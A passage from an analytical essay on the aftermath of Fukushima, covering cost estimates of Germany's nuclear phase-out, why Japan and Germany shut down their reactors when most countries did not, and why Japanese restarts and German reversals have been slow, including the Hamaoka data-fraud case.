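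Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in a revised article under the same title. The original $12 billion was about €10.6 billion at 2017 exchange rates, well above even the top of the new range. People still often quote the $12 billion and the 1,100 deaths, usually without mentioning the revision. The published range is the better one to use. Air pollution is still the largest cost under the new estimate, and even the low end of the range is more per year than the one-off €2.4 billion that the state paid the utilities.

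All these estimates compare the phase-out with a scenario in which Germany kept the ten reactors running through 2017, roughly as the December 2010 extension would have allowed. The estimates would be lower if the baseline were the 2002 law, because several of the oldest reactors would have closed under it within a few years.

### The case for the phase-out

Steffi Lemke, Germany's environment minister when the last reactors closed, defended the phase-out in the Taipei Times. She argued first that no reactor is safe enough to rule out a catastrophe, whether from human error, terrorism or war, and that no insurance policy covers the damage.

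Jarvis and colleagues reply that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or the cost of an accident to find the phase-out worthwhile. Some rough arithmetic supports them. If a severe accident costs €300 billion, avoiding the risk is worth €3 billion a year only if the chance of such an accident at one of the ten reactors is at least 1% a year, or 1 in 1,000 for each reactor. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 14,000 years and had two accidents of the highest grade, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one for every 7,000 years of operation. At that rate, an accident would have to cost about €2 trillion before closing the reactors paid off.

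Two accidents provide very little data for this calculation, and an accident upwind of a large German city might conceivably cost that much. The members of Germany's Ethics Commission who refused to weigh nuclear risks in this way would reject the calculation altogether.

Lemke's point about waste is weaker as an argument for closing reactors early. Germany has no final repository for its spent fuel, and it already needs one for the waste from decades of operation. Closing reactors early only limits how much more waste they add. She also pointed to the price of new reactors, such as Flamanville 3 in France, which is more than €10 billion over budget. That is a good reason not to build one, but Germany was closing reactors it had already built, and they were cheap to run. Jarvis and colleagues assume they cost about 10 dollars per megawatt-hour to run, less than any coal or gas plant.

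A more interesting defence of the phase-out is that it pushed Germany towards renewables. The economists' model uses actual wind and solar output, so it leaves out any growth the phase-out caused. If the closures persuaded voters and investors to support more wind and solar power, the true harm was smaller than the model estimates, but probably not zero. By 2023 Germany had lost about 140 TWh of nuclear output a year and gained about 165 TWh from renewables. To offset the lost nuclear output, the phase-out would have to have caused some 85% of that growth, which is unlikely given the subsidies already in place.

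A 2024 estimate by the engineer Jan Emblemsvåg is at the other extreme. He argued that if Germany had kept the reactors it had in 2002 and built new ones, it could have cut its emissions much further for about half of what it spent on its energy transition. The large savings depend on building new reactors on time and at a reasonable price, and recent projects in France, Britain and Finland make that doubtful. Emblemsvåg may also have counted some money twice, because he adds the investment in renewables to the subsidies that repaid much of it. His estimate concerns a different energy policy over twenty years, so it is of little use for judging the closures of 2011.

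### Costs that few people saw

Hardly anyone could have noticed the deaths as they happened. Japan has around 1.25 million deaths a year, so even 7,710 more would raise the total by only 0.6%. In Germany, 1,100 more would raise it by about 0.1%. Most of the extra deaths in He and Tanaka's results came from heart and lung disease, and when an 84-year-old dies of heart failure in August, her doctor cannot tell whether she would have lived with her air conditioner on. Economists found these deaths by comparing many regions or power plants, and published their first estimates eight years after the accident. The deaths from the evacuation, by contrast, appear in an official count of certified cases.

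This probably made the shutdowns easier to accept politically. Jarvis and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which more than 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. They estimate that it was killing about a thousand people a year at the time. They suggest that people overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents and pay less attention to air pollution. Nobody knows how many supporters would have changed their minds if they had seen the estimate, and those who opposed nuclear power on principle might not have.

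The financial cost was harder to overlook, at least in Japan. From 2012 the ministry published its estimate of the extra fuel cost twice a year, and according to Wakeyama the figure served to show how urgently Japan needed to restart its reactors. People could also see their electricity bills rise. The reactors stayed off anyway, so low visibility cannot fully explain why the country tolerated the cost.

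However, officials feared public anger over higher prices and took about two years to let the utilities raise the regulated part of their rates, as He and Tanaka describe. In the meantime the companies ran losses, and the government relied on appeals to save electricity. The appeals cost households no money, but they made homes less comfortable, and some old people died as a result. Rolling blackouts would have been a much more visible way to share out the shortage, and the government went to great lengths to avoid them after the two weeks of March 2011. It seems to have worried more about whether voters would blame it for the harm than about how large the harm was.

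## Why did Japan and Germany stop their reactors when most countries did not?

About thirty countries were running nuclear reactors in March 2011. Their governments all saw the explosions at Fukushima, but only Japan and Germany shut down a large share of their working reactors within about a year. Anyone who treats these shutdowns as a precedent for halting AI has to explain what set the two countries apart.

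| Country | Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 29% | The last running reactor stops on 5 May 2012 |
| Germany | 23% | Parliament votes on 30 June 2011 to close every reactor |
| Switzerland | 38% | The government decides on 25 May 2011 not to replace its five reactors |
| Belgium | 51% | Parties forming a government agree in October 2011 to keep a 2003 law that closes all reactors by 2025 |
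| Italy | 0% | Voters reject new reactors in June 2011 |
| China | 2% | The government suspends approvals of new reactors on 16 March 2011 and resumes them in October 2012 |
| France | 74% | A law of July 2015 aims to cut the nuclear share to 50% by 2025 but closes no reactor |
| Britain | 16% | Parliament approves eight sites for new reactors in July 2011 |
| United States | 20% | A task force at the nuclear regulator reports on 12 July 2011 that plants can keep running |
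| South Korea | 32% | A new reactor, Shin-Kori 2, enters commercial operation in July 2012 |

Switzerland, Belgium and Italy, which are often listed alongside Germany, did not switch off any working reactors in 2011. The Swiss decision was closer to a freeze on construction, since existing reactors could run for as long as they were safe. Belgium kept a closing date fourteen years away and later abandoned it. Italy had given up nuclear power after Chernobyl and had no reactors to stop. In 2011 it gave up a plan to build four. Its industry minister suspended the plan for a year on 23 March, as Global Issues reported, and more than 90% of voters then rejected it, according to Schreurs (2014) in *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy*.

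*The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster* (Hoffman and Durlak, 2016) counts 13 reactors that closed for good in 2011. Eight were German, four were the wrecked units at Fukushima Daiichi, and one was a British reactor near the end of its life. By its figures, the world's nuclear output fell by 284 TWh between 2010 and 2012. Japan's output fell by 272 TWh and Germany's by about 40, so the other countries together generated slightly more nuclear electricity than before the accident.

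An accident at home does not guarantee a shutdown either. The Soviet Union kept the undamaged reactors at Chernobyl running after the 1986 disaster, and the last one closed only in December 2000. Chernobyl's fallout also reached West Germany, where the authorities told people not to drink milk or let their children play outside. Even so, Germany's nuclear share rose from 31.2% in 1985 to 33.1% in 1990. Germany reacted very differently to Fukushima, which received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, so something must have changed in the 25 years between the two accidents.

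### What an accident can do

Political scientists call an accident like Fukushima a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible and harmful event that moves an issue up the political agenda. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland contrasts the effects of two American accidents. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over an oil spill law. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to less change, because its effects were hard to see and the two sides in the nuclear debate were already entrenched.

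Congress could act quickly after the oil spill partly because it had been arguing about oil spill bills for years. John Kingdon, another political scientist, built a theory around this kind of preparation. He distinguishes three "streams" that normally run separately: the problems people worry about, the solutions that experts and campaigners have worked out, and the politics of the moment, such as elections and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when all three come together in a "policy window". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that the solution usually has to exist beforehand because attention tends to move to another problem before anyone can develop a solution from scratch. They add that most windows close before anyone uses them.

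Germany's earlier phase-out helps explain how it could act so quickly in 2011. The Social Democrats and Greens took from late 1998 to April 2002 to negotiate that phase-out and make it law. In 2011, parliament voted 108 days after the government announced the moratorium. A government starting from nothing could hardly have negotiated closing terms for 17 reactors in that time, but Merkel's coalition could restore the 2002 production allowances and add closing dates.

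The theory is easy to fit to events afterwards, though. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts even a newly appointed judge or an argument between parties as a change that can trigger the politics stream. With a list that broad, one can explain any reform or failure by whether a window was open. Testing the theory requires naming particular conditions and checking whether they were missing in the countries that kept their reactors running.

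### Germany's forty years of preparation

The German anti-nuclear movement began in the 1970s with local disputes, many of which had little to do with radiation. At Wyhl, a village in Baden-Württemberg, winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would change the local climate, according to Uekoetter. Opponents occupied the building site, went to court and collected signatures, and after about a decade they stopped the plant. Protests failed elsewhere, including at Brokdorf, where the reactor went ahead despite violent clashes with the police.

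Germany differed from most countries because these protests produced a party. The Greens formed in 1980, with nuclear power as a defining issue, and entered the federal parliament in 1983. Chernobyl then led the much larger Social Democratic Party, which had been divided over nuclear power, to support a phase-out. West Germany's reactors kept running after the accident because the conservatives and liberals were in power and stayed there after the election of January 1987. But the Greens had gained a future coalition partner, and the two parties passed the phase-out law once they governed together.

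By 2011, German supporters of nuclear power had also lost much of their conviction. According to Uekoetter, German utilities discovered in the 1980s that they had badly overestimated demand, and that the protesters had saved them from building unneeded reactors. After reunification in 1990, nobody seriously proposed a new one. Even when the government extended reactor lifetimes in 2010, it presented nuclear power only as a bridge to renewables. Uekoetter thinks Merkel chose the politically easiest option after Fukushima because there was little point in using up political support to defend a technology that was going to be phased out anyway.

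The extension had also brought protesters back onto the streets. Well before the earthquake, they had planned a human chain from the Neckarwestheim plant to Stuttgart, the capital of Baden-Württemberg, for 12 March 2011, which turned out to be the day after the tsunami. About 60,000 people took part. Arms Control Wonk (2011) points out that the organisers chose Stuttgart because the state was about to vote.

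Hoffman and Durlak cite a count of press coverage between 28 February and 10 April 2011. German newspapers ran 211 articles about the accident's relevance to German plants, while French newspapers ran only 50 about French plants, though France had more than three times as many reactors. This may be partly because an anti-nuclear movement with a party in parliament gives journalists a domestic dispute to report.

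Baden-Württemberg, a state with four reactors, voted on 27 March. The Christian Democrats had governed it for almost six decades, and their premier, Stefan Mappus, had strongly supported the extension. They were still the largest party, with 39% of the vote, but the Greens won just over 24% and the Social Democrats slightly less, according to Blotscher (2011), a blogger writing the next day. The Greens and Social Democrats together had a majority, and Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green to lead a German state.

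### Did Merkel change her mind or count votes?

Merkel announced the moratorium 13 days before that election. The best-known evidence that she did it for votes comes from the minutes of a meeting between her economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, and about 40 leading industrialists on the day of the announcement. According to the minutes, quoted in The Local's *Brüderle admits nuclear reversal electioneering* (2011), he told them that the coming state elections had put the government under pressure, so decisions were "not always rational".

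DW's *Energy vs. Elections* (2011) reports that Brüderle told parliament the minutes were wrong, and that the head of the industry federation backed him. But a member of the federation's executive committee told a newspaper that Brüderle had used the phrases and that the minutes had only shortened them, according to The Local.

He probably did say something like that. But he was speaking to industrialists who wanted cheap electricity, so he had a reason to present the moratorium as a possibly temporary concession to voters. The minutes are good evidence that ministers felt pressure from the election, but much weaker evidence of what Merkel believed.

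The main evidence that Angela Merkel sincerely changed her mind is what she said. Just after the earthquake she told reporters, "We know how safe our plants are." Within days, after a second reactor building had exploded, she was saying Japan had shown that something could happen that was impossible by every scientific benchmark. The Reactor Safety Commission later found that German plants were robust, but that does not refute her new argument, which was about how far anyone should trust calculations of risk like the commission's.

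Merkel's conduct after the Baden-Württemberg election is consistent with both conviction and political prudence. She made the closures permanent even though her party had already lost the state, so she may have believed in them. But the Greens had just shown how many votes the issue could win, and a federal election was due in 2013.

The French, British and American governments had the same information from Japan as Angela Merkel, and none of them reversed its policy. So the information was not enough by itself, although one leader may draw a conclusion that others don't. An election was not enough either. France held local elections on the same Sunday as Baden-Württemberg, and its government refused to reconsider nuclear power. The French Socialists had helped to build the reactors, so voters who wanted to close them had no large opposition party to turn to. In Germany, the conservatives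 faced two parties that had already passed a phase-out.

The election therefore seems to explain the speed of the moratorium better, particularly as the government chose the reactors by age before anyone had examined them. Merkel may well have changed her mind too, but that isn't needed to explain the reversal. The decision did hurt her standing among her usual allies. By the end of March, German business groups were publicly demanding a return to "rational and reliable" policies, according to European Sources Online's *German business calls for 'rational' policies* (2011).

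Hoffman and Durlak explain the German decision differently, stressing a renewable energy industry that was ready to take over, the old cultural and political ties between Germany and Japan, and the moral clarity of the Ethics Commission. The renewable industry is a plausible factor. The ties with Japan are less convincing, because German politicians kept repeating that Japan was a high-tech country with high safety standards, which was just as true from a French or American point of view. The Ethics Commission came too late to explain the government's change of direction, though it probably made the law easier to pass.

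A comparison of official safety reports from the United States, France and Germany found that they largely agreed that an extreme natural disaster had overwhelmed the Japanese plant and that domestic plants needed only moderate improvements. The American task force made 12 recommendations. The French regulator wanted a "hardened safety core" of essential equipment that would survive extreme events. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission recommended no major change of policy either. If governments had followed their safety experts, all three countries would have kept their reactors.

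### Japan's loss of trust

Japan stopped its reactors because the accident happened there and the public soon stopped believing the people who were supposed to prevent accidents. It had no strong Green party and no phase-out law already prepared.

In 2011 Japan's nuclear regulator was an agency of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Germany had separated the two tasks after Chernobyl by giving nuclear safety to a new environment ministry, as Schreurs notes. Japan's parliament set up its own commission of inquiry, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. It concluded that the accident was "man-made" and that the government, the regulators and TEPCO had "betrayed the nation's right to be safe from nuclear accidents", according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). Scientific American summarised the main charge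 as long-standing collusion between the regulators and the industry. This is usually called regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

The inquiry came too late to have caused the shutdown. The commission delivered its report on 5 July 2012, two months after the last reactor had stopped. On the same day, the first restarted reactor at Ohi began supplying electricity again. The report officially confirmed existing distrust and strengthened the case for the independent regulator that took over that September.

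People had older reasons for this distrust. In 2002 TEPCO admitted that it had falsified safety records for years. By April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were off for inspections, and the company had to win over local leaders before it could restart them. Something similar happened across the whole country after 2011. In July 2011 Kyushu Electric admitted that employees had been told to pose as ordinary citizens and send in messages of support during a televised discussion about restarting the Genkai reactors. The news broke on the day the stress tests were announced, while the governor of Saga was still deciding whether to trust the company and the ministry.

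Distrust made restarts harder because a governor who agreed to one was vouching for the regulator's judgment to voters who no longer trusted it. If he waited, the utility and its customers across the region bore most of the cost. National business groups wanted the reactors back and helped defeat Noda's phase-out plan in September 2012, but they had much less influence over a governor whose voters lived near the plant.

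Business lobbies in both countries opposed the loss of nuclear power. They failed to persuade the German parliament, and although they persuaded the Japanese cabinet, that did not restart any reactors.

### Which conditions survive the comparison?

A low nuclear share is the easiest explanation to test, but it fits the evidence poorly. Britain and the United States depended on nuclear power less than Germany did, and both kept their reactors. Belgium got half its electricity from reactors and still confirmed its phase-out law, at least for a time. Only France supports the explanation. It got 74% of its electricity from reactors and could not have closed them all within a few years. Even its 2015 law aimed only to reduce the share, a target that France later postponed. But France also had a state-owned utility, a large reactor industry and a political class that had backed nuclear power for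 decades, so its high share was not the only reason it kept its reactors. A quick shutdown may well be impossible above some level of dependence, but that level would have to be higher than the roughly 30% that Japan gave up.

The availability of substitutes seems to matter more than nuclear power's share of electricity. Japan and Germany both had old oil and gas plants to spare, and Germany also had growing renewables and neighbours to trade with. South Korea, which like Japan could not import electricity, had much less room. In September 2011, an unexpected heatwave forced its grid operator to impose rolling blackouts even though its reactors were in normal service. If South Korea had tried to copy Japan, it would have faced blackouts almost at once. Substitutes only make a shutdown easier to bear, however, and do not give a country a reason to start one. The United States had plenty of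 spare gas plants and increasingly cheap gas, but did not try to replace its reactors with them.

South Korea also shows that distrust achieves little by itself. In 2012 the public learned that staff at the country's oldest reactor had kept a complete loss of power secret for a month, and later that year that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts. More forgeries came to light in 2013. The authorities stopped several reactors while the operator replaced the parts, then let them run again. Trust in the industry had suffered badly, but no Korean governor or mayor had a customary right to keep a reactor off. In Germany the regulator's competence was hardly an issue, yet the reactors closed anyway. Distrust seems to matter only where a restart depends on officials who answer to a distrustful public.

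The American state of Vermont had organised opposition to its nuclear reactor and hostile local politicians even before the Fukushima accident, but unlike the governor of Niigata, it had no say over whether the reactor could operate. In February 2010 its senate voted 26 to 4 against letting Vermont Yankee, a reactor of the same general design as those at Fukushima Daiichi, run beyond the end of its licence in 2012. The federal regulator issued a 20-year extension on 21 March 2011, ten days after the earthquake. Vermont still tried to close the plant, but in January 2012 a federal judge ruled that it could not, because only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. The reactor ran until the end of 2014, when its owner closed it for commercial reasons.

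The veto over restarts is therefore the best candidate for explaining Japan's shutdown, but only in combination with the inspection rule, which stopped the reactors first. Taiwan's slower shutdown offers some support, because its reactors would also stop unless somebody acted to keep them running. Their 40-year licences ran out one after another, and the last reactor stopped when its licence expired in May 2025, even though voters in 2018 had repealed the legal deadline of 2025 for ending nuclear power.

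Organised opposition seems necessary for a country to give up nuclear power by law or referendum, as Germany did, since every country that chose to do so had a substantial movement behind the choice. In Japan, by contrast, protests peaked in the summer of 2012, after the reactors had already stopped. But opposition is not sufficient. France had a large movement in the 1970s and a Green party, but its protests in 2011 drew between 1,000 and 5,000 people each and little press attention, according to Hoffman and Durlak. In the United States, support for building more plants fell from 57% in 2008 to 43% after the accident, but no party with a chance of governing took up the cause of closing existing plants.

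An existing plan to leave nuclear power may be the strongest condition for a shutdown. Germany and Belgium had phase-out laws that were still in force or had only recently been weakened, and Italy had already left nuclear power once. France, Britain, the United States, South Korea and China had no such plan and did not leave. Switzerland is a partial exception because it decided to phase out nuclear power even though its government had been considering applications for new reactors until the accident.

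Like Germany, Sweden had an old plan to exit nuclear power and a recent, controversial reversal of it, but its government kept the reversal after Fukushima. Swedish voters chose in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, and two reactors closed, in 1999 and 2005. In June 2010 parliament narrowly voted to allow replacements, a few months before Germany extended the lives of its own reactors. The Swedish government won an election that September and did not face another until 2014, and the opposition had no equivalent of the Baden-Württemberg state election to campaign in. An exit plan apparently leads to a shutdown only when the government could soon lose an important election.

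On this evidence, Germany's deliberate shutdown needed an existing legal plan for ending nuclear power, an opposition that could win power on the issue, and a government that expected to suffer politically if it did nothing. Japan's shutdown needed a rule that stopped reactors by default, local officials who could prevent a restart, and enough distrust to make them use that power. In both countries, other power plants had to be able to meet most of the demand for electricity.

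### How little so few countries can prove

These conclusions rest on very few cases. Six conditions that a country either has or lacks can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways. The ten countries in the table, plus Sweden and Taiwan, cover at most 12 of these combinations, so most have no example. For instance, no country has combined Japan's inspection rule and local consent with full public trust in the regulator.

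The conditions were also connected, so it is impossible to know whether the reactors would still have closed if one of them had been absent. In Germany, the Greens owed much of their strength to the protests. The phase-out law existed because of the Greens, and the coalition that passed it also passed the subsidies under which the renewable industry grew.

Adding more countries to the comparison is of limited help. *Radioactive reversal* (2017), a University of Delaware doctoral dissertation, covers 49 countries with a logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how factors such as regime type, energy security and public acceptance change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. But most countries outside the nuclear thirty had no reactors to stop, and a common rule of thumb is to have around ten instances of the outcome for each factor, so testing six factors properly would take about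 sixty shutdowns. There were two quick shutdowns after Fukushima, and they came about in different ways, so each explanation rests on a single country.

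## Why have the shutdowns been so hard to reverse?

By early 2026 the leaders of Japan and Germany both wanted more nuclear power. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, was pushing for new reactors, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had called the phase-out "a serious strategic mistake". Yet Japan had only 11 reactors running that August, and each idle reactor needs several approvals before it can restart. Germany had no reactors running, and their owners are dismantling them.

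### What a restart in Japan requires

In 2012 Japan's parliament created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a regulator independent of the economy ministry. In July 2013 the NRA introduced stricter standards for earthquakes, tsunamis, backup power and cooling. Before the accident, existing reactors could generally keep running under the standards of their original licences, but the law now required them to meet the new standards too. Every idle reactor therefore needed a new approval before it could restart.

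To restart a reactor, the operator needs the NRA to approve the plant's new basic design, detailed design and operating rules. It also has to build the upgrades, pass a final inspection and obtain local consent. According to the trade magazine POWER, the three parts of the review can run in parallel, and the final inspections averaged 137 days for the first five reactors. Operators must also add certain safety equipment within five years of the approval of their construction plan, according to EnergyMarketPrice (2025). This includes a backup control centre for use after a terrorist attack. Kyushu Electric missed that deadline at Sendai 1, the first reactor to restart under the new standards, and had to stop it again for most of 2020.

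When the first applications arrived, the regulator expected to spend about six months reviewing each plant, according to Eco-Business' *Japan nuclear operators file for plant safety checks, but early restarts unlikely*. Even the fastest review, of Sendai 1, took 14 months for the basic design alone.

| Reactor | Application | NRA decision on the basic design | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai 1 | July 2013 | Approved September 2014 | August 2015 |
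| Genkai 3 | July 2013 | Approved January 2017 | March 2018 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | September 2013 | Approved December 2017 | January 2026 |
| Tokai 2 | May 2014 | Approved September 2018 | Upgrades due to finish in December 2026 |
| Tomari 3 | July 2013 | Approved July 2025 | Planned for 2027 |
| Tsuruga 2 | November 2015 | Refused November 2024 | None |

*Japan's Nuclear Power Targets from Impossible (2030) to Hardly Achievable (2040)* puts the average wait for all reactors that have applied to restart at nearly 14 years. This includes forecasts for reactors that are still waiting, so it could turn out too high or too low. Most of the reactors that have already restarted had much shorter waits, probably because there were fewer difficult questions about their sites.

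The slow reactors were held up at different steps. Tomari 3 is Japan's newest reactor, but its review took twelve years, much of it spent on whether a fault at the site was active. Tokai 2 passed its review in a little over four years, and its owner has been working on the upgrades ever since, according to JAIF's *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2025). The NRA turned down Tsuruga 2 because the owner could not satisfy it about a fault that might run under the reactor. JAIF reports that this was the NRA's first rejection under the new standards.

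### A court stops a running reactor

A court can still order a reactor shut after it has passed all these steps. Takahama 3, in Fukui prefecture, restarted on 29 January 2016. On 9 March the district court in Otsu, in neighbouring Shiga, issued an injunction against it, and Kansai Electric shut the reactor down the next day. According to JAIF's *Otsu District Court Once More Rules against Operation of Takahama-3 and -4* (2016), this was the first time a Japanese court had barred an online reactor from operating.

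Twenty-nine residents of Shiga, part of which lies within 30 km of the plant, brought the case. By custom, the host prefecture had a say over the restart but Shiga did not, so a lawsuit was one of the few ways Shiga's residents could object. The judge found problems with the plant's earthquake and tsunami protection and with the evacuation plans, although the NRA had approved the reactors. Kansai Electric replied that the ruling had no scientific or technical basis.

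An injunction of this kind takes effect at once, even if the company appeals. Kansai Electric said the shutdown of Takahama 3 and 4 cost it about ¥300 million a day, according to JAIF's *Otsu District Court Upholds Temporary Injunction against Takahama 3&4, Keeping It Closed* (2016). The Osaka High Court considered the injunction mistaken and lifted it about a year later, as World Nuclear News' *High court lifts Takahama injunction* reports. At the company's rate, the year had cost it roughly ¥110 billion.

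The Hiroshima High Court ordered the suspension of the Ikata 3 reactor, on the island of Shikoku, in December 2017 and again in January 2020, but Shikoku Electric got both orders overturned. Lately the courts have mostly sided with the utilities. Jiji Press' *Court Rejects Bid to Halt Western Japan N-Reactor* lists four rulings in favour of Ikata 3 between March 2024 and February 2026, each from a different court. In July 2026 a Kyoto court also rejected a suit by about 3,400 people to halt two reactors at Ohi, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Court Nixes Suit Seeking Halt of Oi Nuclear Plant*.

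Lawsuits therefore explain some of the delay, but much less than the safety review and the construction work do. They also add a risk that a utility can't remove by complying with the standards. Opponents of Ikata 3 could try several courts, and the company had to win in all of them to keep the reactor running.

### Why dropping the zero-nuclear plan restarted nothing

Japan's government gave up on a phase-out early. Yoshihiko Noda's cabinet never formally adopted its September 2012 plan to end nuclear power by the late 2030s, and the Liberal Democratic Party dropped the plan after winning the election that December. In its April 2014 energy plan, the new government called nuclear power an important source of steady electricity, though it also promised to depend on nuclear power as little as possible.

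But the phase-out plan had not kept the reactors off. It would have banned new reactors and closed each existing one after 40 years, but until then any reactor that the new regulator, the NRA, considered safe could have run. Most of the fleet could therefore have operated through the 2010s under the plan. Dropping it changed what might happen after about 2030, but did not help restart a reactor that lacked the NRA's approval in 2013.

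The new government could not grant that approval itself, because the NRA was independent. It could have asked parliament to weaken the regulator or relax the standards. But parliament had created the NRA because the old regulator had been too close to the industry, and interfering with the new one would have confirmed the public's suspicions and given governors who already hesitated to approve restarts another reason to refuse. The ruling party's best hope of restarting the reactors was to leave the regulator alone, even though that was slow.

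### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6

The sixth reactor at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant shows how these obstacles add up. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami did not damage it, but after it stopped for an inspection in March 2012, it did not run again for 13 years and 10 months.

TEPCO applied for a review in September 2013, after local authorities had at first rebuffed its plans, and got approval for the basic design in December 2017. Construction, security failures and local politics took up the next eight years. In 2020 an employee entered the control room with a colleague's ID card, and the NRA later found that equipment for detecting intruders had been out of order. In April 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible. It then inspected the company's corrections in stages and, according to its annual report, was still deciding in September 2022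 what to check. The NRA lifted the ban at the end of 2023, and the governor of Niigata approved the restart in November 2025.

TEPCO meant to start the reactor on 20 January 2026 but had to investigate a faulty alarm first, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s TEPCO restarts world’s biggest nuclear plant*. Operators began withdrawing the control rods the following evening. Another alarm soon interrupted the work, and TEPCO suspended operation. In March a damaged electrical circuit set off an alarm again, and TEPCO shut the reactor down for repairs. Commercial operation, which TEPCO had planned for late February, began on 16 April.

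Takeyuki Inagaki, the plant's superintendent, told CNA that half of the people working at Unit 6 had never worked at an operating plant (*Japan restarts operations at world's largest nuclear plant*). TEPCO sent them to running reactors elsewhere to learn the normal heat, noise, vibration and smell of the machinery, so that they would notice when something was wrong. Inagaki said the first fault had not been serious enough to require an immediate stop, but he halted the work because his staff were worried about continuing. It is hard to say whether a more experienced crew would have continued, or whether continuing would have been wise.

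TEPCO has spent nearly ¥1.2 trillion on safety upgrades at the plant since 2011. At 2013 prices, the gas needed to replace a 1 GW reactor for a year costs about ¥77 billion, so Unit 6, with 1.36 GW, saves around ¥105 billion a year. At that rate, Unit 6 would take more than eleven years to recover the cost of the upgrades. If Unit 7 also returns, the two reactors could do it in under six, but TEPCO does not expect to finish the work on Unit 7 until August 2029. The expense still makes sense if both reactors run for decades, but it would have been far harder to justify for a small reactor close to the end of its life.

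### How much of the fleet has come back

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 was the fifteenth reactor to restart, out of 33 that Japan still counts as operable. Restarted reactors still have to stop for inspections and repairs, which helps explain why only 11 were running in August 2026.

The other 21 of the original 54 reactors are permanently closed. Six were at Fukushima Daiichi. Owners retired the other 15, in many cases because the reactors were too old or too small to justify the upgrades. If a reactor has 20 years left, its owner can recover the cost of an expensive upgrade over 20 years of producing cheap electricity. If the reactor sits idle for ten of those years, the owner has only ten years to recover the same cost.

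Japan's lawmakers have tried to slow this loss. A law that took full effect in 2025 allows an operator to add the years spent under review to the usual 60-year operating limit, so a long review no longer uses up a reactor's permitted life. Trained staff still retire and equipment still ages during the review.

Japan's energy plan of February 2025 dropped the aim of reducing dependence on nuclear power and called for its "maximum" use, partly because the government expected AI data centres to need a lot of electricity. *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (The Japan News, 2026) gives the target as 20% of electricity by fiscal 2040, up from less than 10% when Unit 6 restarted. If Japan uses about 1,000 TWh that year, the target is 200 TWh. The restarted reactors recently ran at 80.5% of their maximum output, according to JAIF, and at that rate 200 TWh would take about 28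 GW of reactors. The 33 operable reactors have a total capacity of 33 GW, so Japan would have to restart most of the idle ones or build new ones. In July 2026 the government announced that it wanted to replace two to five reactors by the 2040s.

Electricity bills give local politicians a reason to support restarts. TEPCO's customers pay at least 10% more than those of Kansai Electric and Kyushu Electric, which have restarted more reactors. Hokkaido Electric has promised to cut household bills by 11% if the Tomari 3 reactor restarts, and Hokkaido's governor approved the restart in December 2025.

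### The false earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric closed its Hamaoka plant in 2011 at the prime minister's request, then applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two of the plant's reactors. The company has said it had been submitting irregular earthquake data since 2012.

To decide how strong a plant must be, engineers simulate the shaking from the worst earthquake they expect. Chubu told the regulator that it ran 20 simulations for this, each under different conditions, and used the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) describes what its employees actually did. They picked the simulation they wanted and then chose 19 others that made it look average. Suppose honest simulations give an average shaking of 1,000 units. An engineer who prefers a result of 800 can keep running simulations until he has 19 others that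 average about 800, and the plant then appears to need less reinforcement. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper practices in at least 208. The committee reported on 14 September 2026 that senior managers had pressed staff to restart the reactors as soon as possible and that Chubu Electric had failed to act on two internal warnings. The Straits Times' *Japan’s top Chubu execs to resign, application to restart nuclear reactors withdrawn* covers these findings and the resignations of the president and the chairman. Employees had also overwritten data after the regulator began asking questions, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications*.

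Chubu formally withdrew its application on 25 September. It plans to apply again, but the review would start from scratch. "We don’t know how long it will take before we can trust them," an official at the regulator said, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric in Tough Spot after N-Plant Data Fraud*.

Hamaoka 3 is 39 years old. Jiji Press points out that Chubu probably can't add the lost years to the 60-year limit, because the law excludes delays that are the operator's own fault. If a new review took twelve years, as at Tomari, the reactor would be at least 51 when it restarted and could run for nine years at most. Chubu may decide the upgrades are no longer worth it.

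The fraud could also hurt other utilities. The NRA had been reviewing Hamaoka for about a decade and had approved some of the data. The Independent's *Watchdog halts a Japanese nuclear plant's safety review* reports that the agency began to investigate only after a tip from a whistleblower. Opponents of restarts elsewhere can now ask what the NRA has missed at those plants. An analyst quoted when the scandal broke thought other reactors would probably keep running under closer scrutiny, and the government says its policy has not changed. So far the main damage is to Chubu's plant, but governors deciding on restarts have a new reason to wait.

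### Dismantling in Germany

A German operator cannot apply for a restart in the same way, because the 2011 law set a date on which its right to produce electricity ended. The law also requires the owner of a closed plant to dismantle it promptly. RWE cited that duty in April 2026, when dpa-AFX asked about restarting reactors (*'Hüah! auf einem toten Pferd'?*). PreussenElektra, which owns Isar 2 and Brokdorf, said it had removed large components, many systems were out of service, and it considered its plants impossible to reactivate. EnBW calls the dismantling of its five reactors practically irreversible, according to Világgazdaság's *Óriási csalódás* (2026). At Gundremmingen, demolition crews blew up both cooling towers in October 2025.

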